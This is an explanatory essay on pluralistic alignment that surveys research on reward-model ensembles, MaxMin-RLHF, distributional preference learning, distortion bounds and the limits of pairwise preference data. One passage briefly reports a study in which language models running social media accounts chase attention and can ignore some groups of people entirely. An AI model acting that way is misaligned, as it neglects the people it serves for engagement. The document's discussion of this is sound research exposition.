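A game with log-odds payoffs and an entropy term matches preferences exactly only when the Bradley-Terry model holds. For other populations, a developer can train several reward models whose rankings can differ, as people's do. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes an ensemble of reward models with weights that add up to 1. The ensemble's preference for y over y' is the total weight of the models that give y the higher reward. The ensemble is perfectly pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, this total equals the share of people who prefer y to y'.

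Three reward models are enough for the cyclic example, which no single reward can represent:

| Weight | r(A) | r(B) | r(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 20% | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 40% | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Reward models with 80 per cent of the weight rank A above B, models with 60 per cent rank B above C, and models with 60 per cent rank C above A. These percentages exactly match the population's preference probabilities, even though each model ranks the three options consistently.

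Taking a vote among the models matters because averaging their scores would produce a single reward again. The averages would be 2.2 for A, 1.8 for B and 2.0 for C, which ranks the responses A, C, B, as the Bradley-Terry fit did.

A vote depends only on which reward is higher, so a single model always predicts 0 or 100 per cent. A voting ensemble therefore needs four models to reproduce the consistent example, whereas one Bradley-Terry reward is enough.

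### Which preferences an ensemble can reproduce

An ensemble is a mixture of rankings, so it can reproduce a set of preference probabilities only if some population of consistent people could have produced them. For three responses, this is possible exactly when

1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

The condition is necessary because, in any ranking, either one or two of the statements "A is above B", "B is above C" and "C is above A" are true. Three true statements would form a cycle, and three false ones would form the reverse cycle. The average number of true statements in a population must therefore lie between 1 and 2.

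We can show that this is sufficient using a circle with a circumference of 1. We lay three arcs end to end along it, with lengths P(A over B), P(B over C) and P(C over A). Their total length is between 1 and 2, so they cover every point on the circle once or twice. We then pick a random point and call a statement such as "A over B" true if its arc covers the point. Each statement is true with the right probability, and one or two of the three are always true, which gives a ranking. The ends of the arcs divide the circle into at most four pieces, each with one ranking, so we never need more than four reward models.

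In the cyclic example the sum is 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2, just within the limit. If all three majorities were 70 per cent, the sum would be 2.1, and no ensemble could reproduce them, because some people's choices would have to be inconsistent. A pairwise preference model could still represent these majorities.

With more responses, every group of three must meet the condition. This is enough for up to five responses, but six or more must also meet further conditions. Halpern and colleagues show that if an exact ensemble for m responses exists, one exists with at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 models, which is 46 for ten responses. They also prove that finding such an ensemble is NP-hard, so there is no efficient method for large m unless P = NP. A fast test for whether a mixture of rankings can produce a given set of probabilities would also solve the well-known hard problem of ordering the points of a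 network so that as few arrows as possible point backwards.

### How many models are enough

A developer who accepts a small error needs fewer models. Halpern and colleagues call an ensemble ε-pairwise calibrated if the average squared difference between its vote shares and the human shares is at most ε. The average is over prompts and over pairs of responses drawn from the language model before tuning. They prove that 1/(4ε) models, rounded up, are always enough to meet this standard.

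The proof uses random sampling. Suppose we pick k people at random and give each a reward model that ranks responses as that person does. If a share P of the population prefers y to y', the share in our sample has variance P(1 − P)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The mean squared error over all prompts and pairs, averaged over possible samples, is therefore at most 1/(4k), so at least one sample of k people has an error no larger than that.

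Limiting the typical error to ten percentage points (ε = 0.01) takes 25 models, five points takes 100, and one point takes 2,500. These numbers do not depend on the number of prompts or responses, because each model represents one person's preferences on every prompt. The theorem assumes that a reward model can represent each person's preferences, and it shows only that a good ensemble exists. A developer can't build one this way without knowing the sampled people's preferences on every prompt.

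Halpern and colleagues also consider whether a calibrated ensemble has to include models with extreme views. They call a model an outlier if it disagrees with a random person far more often than the best possible model does. Removing the outliers increases the calibration error by a limited amount. This guarantee is of little use when opinion is divided, though. If even the best model disagrees with people on 37 per cent of comparisons, a model that disagrees on 74 per cent doesn't count as an outlier at any setting the theorem allows. Removing unusual models also conflicts with exact matching if some people hold the views those models represent.

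### Training an ensemble

Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble one model at a time. They fit the first reward model to the share of labellers who preferred each response, rather than to a majority label. They fit each later model to the human share minus the ensemble's share for every pair. After adding each model, they choose all the weights again to minimise the squared error.

When few people label each pair, the recorded shares are noisy. If people split 60 to 40 on a pair and four of them label it, the noise adds 0.06 to the expected squared error of every ensemble, including a perfect one. The ensemble with the lowest expected error is still the best calibrated, because the noise adds the same amount to each.

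The procedure can stall even when an exact ensemble exists. Consider the cyclic example with unlimited data and every pair shown equally often in both orders. The first model ranks the responses A, C, B. The next one ranks them B, C, A to correct the errors, and the best weights are 53 and 47 per cent. But the model after that ranks them A, C, B again, so the ensemble stops improving. It then predicts shares of 53, 47 and 47 per cent for A over B, B over C and C over A, when the true shares are 80, 60 and 60. Every new model is a single score fitted to the remaining errors, so it has the same difficulty with cycles as the original reward model. (This calculation is not in the paper, and training on real data may not stall in the same way.)

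Halpern and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, with eight reward models for each. All the models started from fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, a small language model.

| Dataset | Pairs | Labellers per pair | Average majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.56 | 84% |

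People labelled every dataset except PersonalLLM, where ten existing reward models did the labelling. On prompts held out from training, ensembles of two to four models had a lower error on all four datasets than any single voting model could achieve. The improvement tapered off at about six models.

The limit for a single model is a weak baseline, because such a model must predict 0 or 100 per cent for every pair. An ensemble that gives equal weight to any reward model and its exact reverse predicts 50 per cent for every pair, and its average squared error is below the single-model limit whenever the average majority is below 75 per cent. The average majority is below 75 per cent in MultiPref and, narrowly, in HelpSteer2, so an ensemble could beat the limit on those datasets without learning anything about people's preferences. The results on PersonalLLM and Reddit TL;DR are better evidence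 that the method learns something. A harder test would compare the ensemble with one Bradley-Terry reward model that predicts proportions.

The models in each ensemble also ranked responses differently from one another, although they were most alike on Reddit TL;DR. In Halpern and colleagues' examples, the differences are often in tone. For the question of whether the Bible is based on facts, five models from one ensemble all favoured cautious, neutral answers with different emphases. For the question of which sport is hardest, two of the five favoured the same response.

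### Protecting the worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) also train several reward models, but they use them to find a single policy that maximises the average reward of whichever group of labellers is worst off, with a KL penalty. To find the groups, they start with one reward model for each, assign every labeller to the model that best explains that person's choices, refit the models, and repeat. The developer must choose the number of groups and know which labels came from the same person.

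The MaxMin objective does not depend on group size. If the three groups in the cyclic example have the rewards in the table at the start of this section, the MaxMin policy without a KL penalty gives each response a third of the time, and every group gets an average reward of 2. The policy would be the same if the groups made up 98, 1 and 1 per cent of the population. If customers split 90 to 10 between two dishes, and each group's reward is 1 for its favourite and 0 for the other, the policy recommends each dish half the time.

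MaxMin is a reasonable way to protect a minority, but it does not match preferences. It works best when one response can satisfy everyone. In an experiment with GPT-2, a small, older language model, 80 per cent of simulated labellers wanted film reviews with positive sentiment and 20 per cent wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin produced reviews that were positive and short.

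Chakraborty and colleagues also ran a larger experiment that used GPT-4 to simulate the labellers. When the two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70 per cent of the time. When that group was outnumbered ten to one, accuracy fell to 42 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Judged by the minority's preferences, a policy trained on the single reward won 45 per cent of comparisons with the untuned model, and the MaxMin policy won 60 per cent. The method also sorted all the simulated labellers into the right groups within a few rounds, but the groups had been given clearly distinct preferences. Halpern and colleagues doubt that real people fall into such stable groups, since labellers who share every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

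More recent work often models individuals instead of groups. A 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues describes methods that give each user a personal reward function. Few users supply enough comparisons to train their own reward model, so these methods combine a small number of shared components in different proportions for each person. This can give individuals what they want, but it requires data about each person and does not by itself determine how the model should answer someone without such data.

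Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Active Alignment*, also divide people into groups, but they mix language models instead of rewards. They train a separate model to imitate each group's answers and define a policy as a weighted average of these models. If each model imitated its group perfectly and the weights were the groups' shares of the population, the mixture would reproduce the population's answers. However, they study language models that run social media accounts and set their own weights to attract attention, stay consistent and differ from their competitors. They find that these accounts can ignore some groups entirely.

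### Drawing a policy from the ensemble

To get answers from a calibrated ensemble, Halpern and colleagues suggest tuning one policy to each reward model. The system could then show users a range of answers, merge them into one, or choose the policy that suits a particular user. It could also pick a policy at random, with probability equal to its reward model's weight, and give that policy's answer.

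Suppose the developer picks a reward model at random each time and outputs the response it scores highest. If the mix of rankings among the models matches the mix in the population, each response appears as often as people rank it first. In the cyclic example, A appears 40 per cent of the time, B 20 per cent and C 40 per cent. Social choice theorists call this rule random dictatorship, because it is equivalent to choosing one person at random and giving them their first choice.

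First-choice shares are a natural target when the Bradley-Terry model fails, because they exist for any population of rankings, even one whose majority preferences form a cycle. Adding paraphrases of response C also leaves its total share unchanged, because the people who like C best divide their first choices among its phrasings.

This target's main weakness is that it ignores how people rank the responses below their first choice. If half the people rank the responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, the policy never gives B, although B may be the best compromise.

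The developer must also tune each policy hard enough that it nearly always gives the response its reward model scores highest. With a uniform reference policy and tau equal to 1, the three rewards for the cyclic example produce a mixture of 38, 27 and 35 per cent. Calibration does not rule out such rewards, because it constrains only their order, not the size of the gaps between them. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that their definition describes policies accurately only when the KL penalty is weak.

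### Why pairwise shares do not reveal first choices

Even a perfectly calibrated ensemble can have the wrong first-choice shares. In the consistent example, the circle construction gives these four models:

| Ranking | Weight |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 41.7% |
| B, A, C | 33.3% |
| C, A, B | 14.3% |
| A, C, B | 10.7% |

The reward models' weighted votes reproduce all three preference probabilities exactly. But the models that rank A, B and C first carry 52, 33 and 14 per cent of the weight, while 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the population rank those options first.

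The earlier variation on the consistent example had different first-choice shares but the same preference probabilities, so no method trained only on anonymous pairwise shares can rule out this kind of error. Suppose, more simply, that in one population all six rankings of A, B and C are equally common. In another, half of people rank them A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Both populations split evenly on every pair, but the first-choice shares are a third each in the first population and 50, 0 and 50 per cent in the second. Such a method receives the same input for both populations and must return the same policy, so it fails to match the first-choice shares of at least one. This applies to reward models, Nash learning and ensembles, however much data they have.

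The error can be large. Suppose there are ten responses and people split evenly on every pair. The two responses that a policy gives least often have at most 20 per cent of its probability between them. The population could consist of two equal groups with opposite rankings, each with a different one of these two responses at the top. The policy would then give at least 80 per cent of its probability to responses that are nobody's first choice.

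The comparisons usually limit what share of people could rank each option first. In the consistent example, they imply that between 52 and 67 per cent of people rank A first, between 19 and 33 per cent rank B first, and at most 14 per cent rank C first. The preference-matching policy of 60, 30 and 10 per cent is within these ranges, but the comparisons determine those exact shares only if we assume that people follow the Luce model.

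The cycle does not prevent matching first choices in the cyclic example, because the comparisons completely determine the first-choice shares. No ranking can make all three statements true, and their probabilities add up to exactly 2, so everyone's ranking must make two of them true. Only the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B do this, and the preference probabilities imply that their shares are 40, 20 and 40 per cent.

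### What extra data would help

Asking people for their favourite response is still the simplest remedy. A full ranking from each person also shows how their choices on different pairs are related, which is lost when we record only the share of people who prefer each response in a pair.

A developer can learn the same thing from comparisons by recording who made each one. With three responses, two comparisons per person are enough. If people compare A with B and A with C, those who choose A both times are the people who rank A first. A third of people would do this in the population with six equally common rankings, and half would in the population with two opposite rankings.

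With four responses, two comparisons per person are no longer always enough to determine what share of people rank a response first. Suppose 25 per cent of people in one population rank A first and 75 per cent rank it third. In another population, 75 per cent rank A second and 25 per cent rank it last. In both, the other three responses fill the remaining places in random order. If each person makes the same two comparisons, the joint results have the same distribution in both populations, whichever two are chosen. For instance, half of people prefer A to B, and a quarter prefer A to both B and C. But a quarter of people rank A first in one population, and nobody does in the other. A developer can find someone's favourite among n responses with n − 1 comparisons, by keeping the winner each time and comparing it with the next response.

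Developers need less data from each person if they make assumptions about how preferences vary. The survey by Halpern and colleagues covers two 2026 papers, by Chidambaram and colleagues and by Ge and colleagues, which assume that each person's reward depends linearly on features of the responses. Under this assumption, one comparison per person is not enough to distinguish some populations that differ in important ways, but two per person identify the whole distribution of preferences under mild conditions. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues obtain a similar result, under their own conditions, by asking people to choose the best of three responses.

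## What comparisons leave out: how strongly people prefer

Suppose 60 per cent of people gain one unit of benefit from response A instead of B, and the other 40 per cent lose ten. If everyone reliably picks the response that is better for them, the comparisons split 60 to 40 in favour of A. But on average people are better off with B, by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 units.

Both a pairwise preference model and a Bradley-Terry reward model can reproduce this split exactly. Nash learning and unpenalised reward maximisation then give A every time, which leaves people 3.4 units worse off on average than if they always got B. A preference-matching policy gives A 60 per cent of the time, which leaves them 2.04 units worse off on average than if they always got B. More comparisons would not help, because they do not record how much anyone loses.

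### What noisy choices reveal

Real people sometimes pick the response they like less, and how often they do so partly reflects how much they care. Suppose each person follows the Bradley-Terry model with their own rewards, so someone who gains d units from A picks it with probability s(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)). People who gain one unit pick A 73 per cent of the time, while people who lose ten almost never pick it. A's share of choices falls from 60 to 44 per cent, so the majority now favours the other response, which is better on average.

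Noise doesn't always correct the result, because s(d) levels off as the gap grows. Someone who loses five units from A picks it 0.7 per cent of the time, and someone who loses ten picks it 0.005 per cent of the time, so the two are hard to tell apart in pooled data. Suppose the 60 per cent gain three units from A instead of one, and the other 40 per cent lose ten. The 60 per cent pick A 95 per cent of the time, so A wins 57 per cent of all comparisons, although B is better by 2.2 units on average.

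Even if each person follows the Bradley-Terry model, the population usually doesn't. Suppose half the people have strengths of 9, 3 and 1 for A, B and C, and the other half have no preference. Across the population, A beats B 62.5 per cent of the time, B beats C 62.5 per cent of the time, and A beats C 70 per cent of the time. The first two results are odds of 5 to 3, so under a Bradley-Terry model the odds of A beating C would be 25 to 9, or 73.5 per cent. The two figures for A against C differ because pooling averages people's probabilities, not their log-odds. Groups with more sharply opposed tastes can even produce a majority cycle, as the three equal groups did earlier.

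According to Halpern and colleagues, if the probability of choosing a response rose linearly with the reward gap, a population's preference probability would depend only on the average gap, and we could tell from it which response was better on average. Under any other relationship, two populations can have the same preference probability but different average gaps, even with only two responses and unlimited data.

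### Hidden context

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell treat differences between people as one kind of hidden context, meaning anything that affects labellers' choices but is not an input to the reward model. A labeller's identity is hidden context if the developer pools everyone's labels. The criterion is also hidden context if some labellers chose the more helpful response and others chose the less harmful one.

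Their main example is a hypothetical chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well off and prefer other content, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This is a small improvement for most users, but low-income students may never learn how they could afford college.

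The fitted reward goes wrong here because it ranks responses by their Borda scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, when labellers compare all pairs equally often and without noise, a response's Borda score is its average percentile, which is the share of responses that a person values less than this one, averaged over people. A student who badly needs the grant information and a student who finds it slightly annoying can therefore affect the score by the same amount.

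They also prove that the fitted order matches the order of average rewards under a fairly restrictive condition. Each person's reward for a response must equal that response's average reward plus a random deviation, and the deviations must be independent and come from the same distribution for every response. The distribution must also meet a mild condition, which normal and uniform distributions satisfy. The grant example violates the main condition because people differ much more about the grant information than about other content.

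They prove that the fit can misrank responses even when majorities always favour the response with the higher average reward. In the earlier example with five labellers, suppose the three who rank the responses Z, X, Y value them at 3, 1 and 0, and the two who rank them X, Y, Z value them at 2, 1 and 0. Z has the highest average reward, at 1.8 against 1.4 for X, and a majority prefers it to each of the others, but the fit still puts X first.

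The three supporters of Z could change this by lying. If they claimed to prefer Y to X, the Borda scores would be 0.8 for X, 1.0 for Y and 1.2 for Z, and Z would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators may have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

Changing the fitting method can't solve the problem in general. They prove that every deterministic method that learns from unlimited anonymous comparisons fails, for some population, to rank responses by average reward.

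### A score with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning (DPL), which estimates a distribution of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide distribution is a sign that hidden context affects how people value the response.

In one version, each response's score has a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. The predicted probability that y beats y' is the chance that a random draw from y's distribution exceeds one from that of y'. In the other version, the model assigns probabilities to a fixed set of evenly spaced scores. Both learn by maximum likelihood from ordinary comparisons. The normal version can't represent a majority cycle, because the response with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

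Researchers tested distributional preference learning (DPL), which predicts a distribution of scores for each response, on a public dataset in which half the comparisons concern helpfulness and half concern harmlessness. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between responses rather than from the spread within each response's distribution. In the version of DPL that uses normal distributions, differences between responses accounted for 89 per cent of the variation with helpfulness labels alone, 77 per cent with harmlessness labels alone, and 53 per cent with both. DPL therefore detected the conflict between the two criteria without information about which one each labeller used.

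They then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, they checked whether the reward model scored the harmful response higher than a safe one. They also measured how often the reward model agreed with human judgments of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

| Reward model | Harmful response scores higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
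| Standard, harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL with fixed scores, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, using a cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the first percentile of a response's distribution, so it is low for any response that some labellers would judge very bad. The improvement came entirely from using this score, since DPL did worse than the standard model when it used the average score. The experiment tested only reward models and did not use them to train a chatbot.

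A cautious score makes sense when the disagreement is about harm, but it does not measure average benefit. In the grant example, it could penalize the information further, because customers are divided over it and a wider distribution lowers the cautious score. DPL learns from the same comparisons as an ordinary reward model, and comparisons alone can't show that the students who want the information need it badly.

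### How much average benefit a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how bad the loss can get. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and assume that each person follows the Bradley-Terry model, with

P(this person picks x over y) = s(beta × (u(x) − u(y)))

Here beta measures how sharply choices respond to utility, and is unrelated to the parameters of that name in earlier sections. If beta is zero, everyone chooses at random. If beta is 4.6, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99 per cent of the time.

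A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the policy it learns. A distortion of 1 means the method always finds the best policy, and a distortion of 3 means that, in the worst case, its policy gives people a third of the best achievable average utility. If the learned policy must stay within a set KL divergence of the reference policy, it is compared with the best policy within that limit.

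With unlimited data, the results for large beta are as follows.

| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About beta/2 | About beta/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about beta, at most of order beta² | At least exponential in beta, and unbounded for some ways of choosing pairs |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least about beta/2 | At least about beta/2 |

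RLHF and DPO share a row because they have the same optimum. The exact figure behind beta/2 is

(beta/2) × (1 + exp(−beta)) / (1 − exp(−beta))

which is 1.08 when beta is 1 and 2.34 when beta is 4.6. Nash learning reaches this figure exactly, so no method that sees one comparison per person can offer a better guarantee.

Gölz and colleagues prove that some loss is unavoidable by constructing a population that splits 50 to 50 on every pair of responses. A minority gets utility 1 from one special response and 0 from all the others. The majority gets utility 0 from the special response and a small utility from each of the others.

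Suppose beta is 4.6 and the majority's small utility is 0.1. Members of the minority then choose the special response 99 per cent of the time, and members of the majority choose it 39 per cent of the time. If the minority is 19 per cent of the population, each response in every pair is chosen about half the time. The special response has an average utility of about 0.19, and every other response has 0.08, but no method can identify the special response from these data. If there are many responses, the learned policy will therefore rarely choose it, and the best policy will have about 2.3 times the learned policy's average utility.

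If each person makes several comparisons, a method might find the special response from the pattern in each person's choices. Gölz and colleagues show that the lower bound still holds for methods that rarely choose a response that loses every pairwise majority vote. These methods include Nash learning and RLHF without a KL limit.

### Why the game does better than a fitted reward

The guarantee for Nash learning follows from one inequality. Let U(x) be the average utility of response x. When beta is 4.6, Gölz and colleagues' general inequality becomes

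P(x over y) − 1/2 ≤ 1.149 × U(x) − 0.49 × U(y)

The number 1.149 is the slope of the choice probability at its steepest point, where two responses are equally good. The number 0.49 is how far the probability rises above one half at the largest possible gap in utility. If choice probabilities rose in a straight line, the two numbers would be equal.

Nash learning finds a policy that wins at least half the time against every allowed opponent. One of these opponents is the policy with the highest average utility. The left side of the inequality, averaged over the responses of both policies, therefore cannot be negative, which gives

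0 ≤ 1.149 × U(Nash) − 0.49 × U(best)

so the best policy is at most 1.149/0.49, or 2.34, times as good. The argument works for any reference policy, any KL limit and any way of choosing the comparison pairs, as long as every pair appears.

RLHF has no such guarantee against the best policy. Without a KL limit, it chooses the response that wins most often against the responses in the comparison data, and those responses may be poor. Gölz and colleagues have to apply the inequality twice to cover this case, which squares the factor to 5.5. They also construct populations on which RLHF does worse than Nash learning is guaranteed to do. At this value of beta, their formula gives a ratio of about 3.1.

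A KL limit can make RLHF much worse. Their construction has three responses, which we illustrate with concrete numbers. Let beta be 4.6, and suppose 96 per cent of people value A at 0.22, B at 0 and C at 1. The other 4 per cent value only B, at 1. The average utility is 0.21 for A and 0.04 for B. When people compare A with B directly, 70 per cent of choices favour A.

A and B both usually lose to C, but B beats it slightly more often, 4.9 per cent of the time compared with 4.6 per cent for A. If C appears in the data more than about 115 times as often as A or B, the comparisons with C determine the fitted rewards, and B gets a higher reward than A. This matters only if the policy can't give C. Suppose the reference policy almost never gives C and the KL limit prevents the tuned policy from giving it much more often. RLHF then gives B almost every time, and people get about a fifth of the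 average utility that A would provide.

Nash learning avoids this because its opponent is subject to the same KL limit and can hardly ever produce C. The result therefore depends mainly on the comparison between A and B, which A wins.

With a beta of 10, the same construction can produce ratios above 600. Ratios this large require people who almost never make mistakes when the gap is wide, and comparison data that differ greatly from the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the comparisons come from the reference policy. They also show that the distortion can be unbounded at any positive beta if the developer chooses the two responses in a pair together instead of drawing them independently.

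Some leaderboards for language models have a similar problem. On Chatbot Arena, users compare responses from two anonymous models, and the site ranks the models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to these comparisons. Gölz and colleagues show that another model could be about beta times as useful to the average user as the top-ranked one. They are also concerned that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often, because the ranking depends on which pairs people see.

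They do not analyse preference matching, but the problem described earlier, with large numbers of bad responses, arises here too. Suppose everyone has the same tastes, one response has utility 1, and 999 others have utility 0. With beta at 4.6, a preference-matching policy gives the good response only 9 per cent of the time, while RLHF without a penalty and Nash learning both give it every time. Adding more bad responses pushes the 9 per cent towards zero, so there is no limit to how many times more utility the other two methods can provide.

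### When everyone agrees

Comparisons can also mislead when all labellers agree. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) assume that a pretrained model has a set of strategies for answering questions, and that further training only changes which strategy it uses for which question. They also assume that a labeller can compare any two strategies on any question and always picks the better response, and that the developer can get unlimited comparisons, including new ones during training.

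The model can't tell exactly which questions suit which strategy, so it must use the same strategy for many different questions. The questions are then like voters, and the strategies like candidates. Suppose a direct strategy gets 80 questions out of 100 right, and a careful one gets them all right but gives answers that take longer to read. A correct direct answer is worth 1, a correct careful answer 0.9 and a wrong answer 0. The direct strategy wins 80 comparisons to 20, even though its average value is 0.8 and the careful strategy's is 0.9.

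Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pretrained model and any training method based on comparisons, this kind of failure is severe on some objective. On that objective, the best model that training could have produced is better than the one it did produce by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. The theorem applies when there are far more questions than strategies or internal states for telling questions apart.

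Their proof divides the questions into groups that the model must handle in nearly the same way, then uses an older construction from voting theory. Suppose there are 100 strategies and ten equal groups of questions, each with a different best strategy. In nine groups, every strategy is worth about 0.01, so the choice hardly matters. In the tenth, the best strategy is worth 1 and the others almost nothing. Comparisons show how the strategies rank in each group, but not in which group the choice matters.

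Any policy uses at least one of the ten leading strategies no more than 10 per cent of the time. If that strategy is the one that matters, the policy's average value is at most 0.019, while always using that strategy would give 0.109.

Noise could help here too, if labellers' error rate depended on the difference in value. Zhao and colleagues accept that earlier work found good policies under this assumption, but they doubt that developers can rely on it, because they would need to know exactly how the error rate depends on the difference. They also prove that large losses are still possible in a different form of the Bradley-Terry model, where a response's strength equals its utility instead of the exponential of its utility. In that model, people choose between utilities of 0.9 and 0.3 with the same probabilities as between 0.09 and 0.03, so the comparisons do not show that the first choice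 matters ten times as much. The possible loss grows in proportion to the number of strategies.

The argument assumes that the model has limited ability to tell questions apart. If it could recognise the 20 hard questions in the first example, it could use the careful strategy only for those, and comparisons would be enough to train it. The argument also assumes that training cannot create new strategies, which Zhao and colleagues describe as a growing consensus but not a settled fact.

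### Why reasoning may suffer more

Zhao and colleagues use their theory to explain why RLHF has worked better for following instructions than for multi-step reasoning. Good reasoning often depends on habits such as checking results and going back to revise earlier steps. These habits waste time on most questions but prevent serious errors on a few, so people comparing responses to a typical question prefer the one without them. Zhao and colleagues expect less of a problem in instruction following and safety training, which depend less on such habits.

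They examined answers from DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, and found that the vast majority of its backtracking served no purpose. In another experiment, they paired two correct answers to each of 50 questions, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, acting as the labeller, preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases, both with standard labelling instructions and with a short request to pick the better response.

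This supports one step of the argument, that a labeller may prefer the more direct of two correct answers. It is less clear that training on such labels would damage a model's reasoning, because no model was trained on them and the labeller was another language model. The preference could also be useful if it taught the model to leave out unnecessary steps. When a program can check the answers, developers can avoid the problem by training the model to increase its share of correct answers, which the direct strategy's better style does not affect.

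### Asking people how much they care

Ratings seem like an obvious remedy. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a model to numerical utilities by least squares recovers each response's average utility, even when there is hidden context. In the opening example, a developer who could observe the gains and losses would correctly choose B.

But ratings may not measure utility on a common scale. If everyone gives their favourite response 10 and the other one 0, A gets an average of 6 and B gets 4. The ratings then contain the same information as the comparisons. People also have more reason to exaggerate when a higher rating gives them more influence. In a single comparison between two responses, they can't do more than choose the one they prefer.

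A developer may need relatively few ratings. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method by Amanatidis and colleagues that keeps distortion below a fixed constant by using some utility ratings in addition to a ranking. The number of ratings is proportional to the square of the logarithm of the number of options, so going from 100 options to 10,000 only quadruples it. The guarantee assumes that the ratings are accurate and comparable.

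Labellers could also flag especially bad responses or say how large a difference is. Zhao and colleagues also suggest asking labellers to declare a tie unless one response is significantly better. In the opening example, the 60 per cent who gain only one unit might then declare a tie, leaving only votes for B. This works if everyone has a similar idea of what counts as significant, but it discards small improvements that could add up.

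Halpern and colleagues mention response times as information that developers can collect without asking labellers extra questions. People may decide faster when they care more, although a careless labeller can also answer quickly.

### Whether average benefit is the right test

All these calculations add one person's gains to another's losses. In 1932 the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could show that one person's satisfaction was greater than another's, and the issue remains disputed. Someone who accepts his argument can still say that 60 per cent of people prefer A, but the claim that B is better by 3.4 units has no factual meaning for them.

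Gölz and colleagues make utilities comparable by assuming that everyone's utilities lie on the same scale from 0 to 1 and that everyone has the same beta. But someone with a utility gap of 0.2 and a beta of 10 chooses between two options with the same probabilities as someone with a gap of 0.4 and a beta of 5. A careful labeller (high beta) with a mild preference therefore looks the same as a careless one (low beta) with a strong preference. Noisy choices show how strong a preference is only if we already know how noisy each person's choices are.

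The ratios also depend on where the utility scale starts. In the example where every pair splits evenly, the average utilities were about 0.19 and 0.08, a ratio of 2.3. If everyone received one extra unit of utility from any response, the averages would be 1.19 and 1.08, and the ratio would be only 1.1, but the loss would still be about 0.11. A large distortion can therefore correspond to a modest loss when all the responses have low utility.

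Worst cases may also be rare. The lower bounds come from populations designed to defeat a method, often with exact balances between groups, so they don't estimate what happens on typical prompts. If most people care about equally strongly, majorities will usually favour the response with the higher average utility. The guarantee for Nash learning is more informative because it covers every population that fits the model. At a beta of 4.6, it ensures that average utility is at least 43 per cent of the best achievable.

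Average benefit can also conflict with fairness. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half of people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. Gölz and colleagues regard a high average as necessary but not sufficient, and ask how to extend their analysis to fairness. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) applies the idea of distortion to groups.

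Giving more weight to strong preferences can be harmful. It helps the low-income students in the grant example, but it would also help a small group that felt strongly about imposing its views on everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Comparisons record only which response each person chose, which limits such a group's influence but also hides the students' need for the grant.
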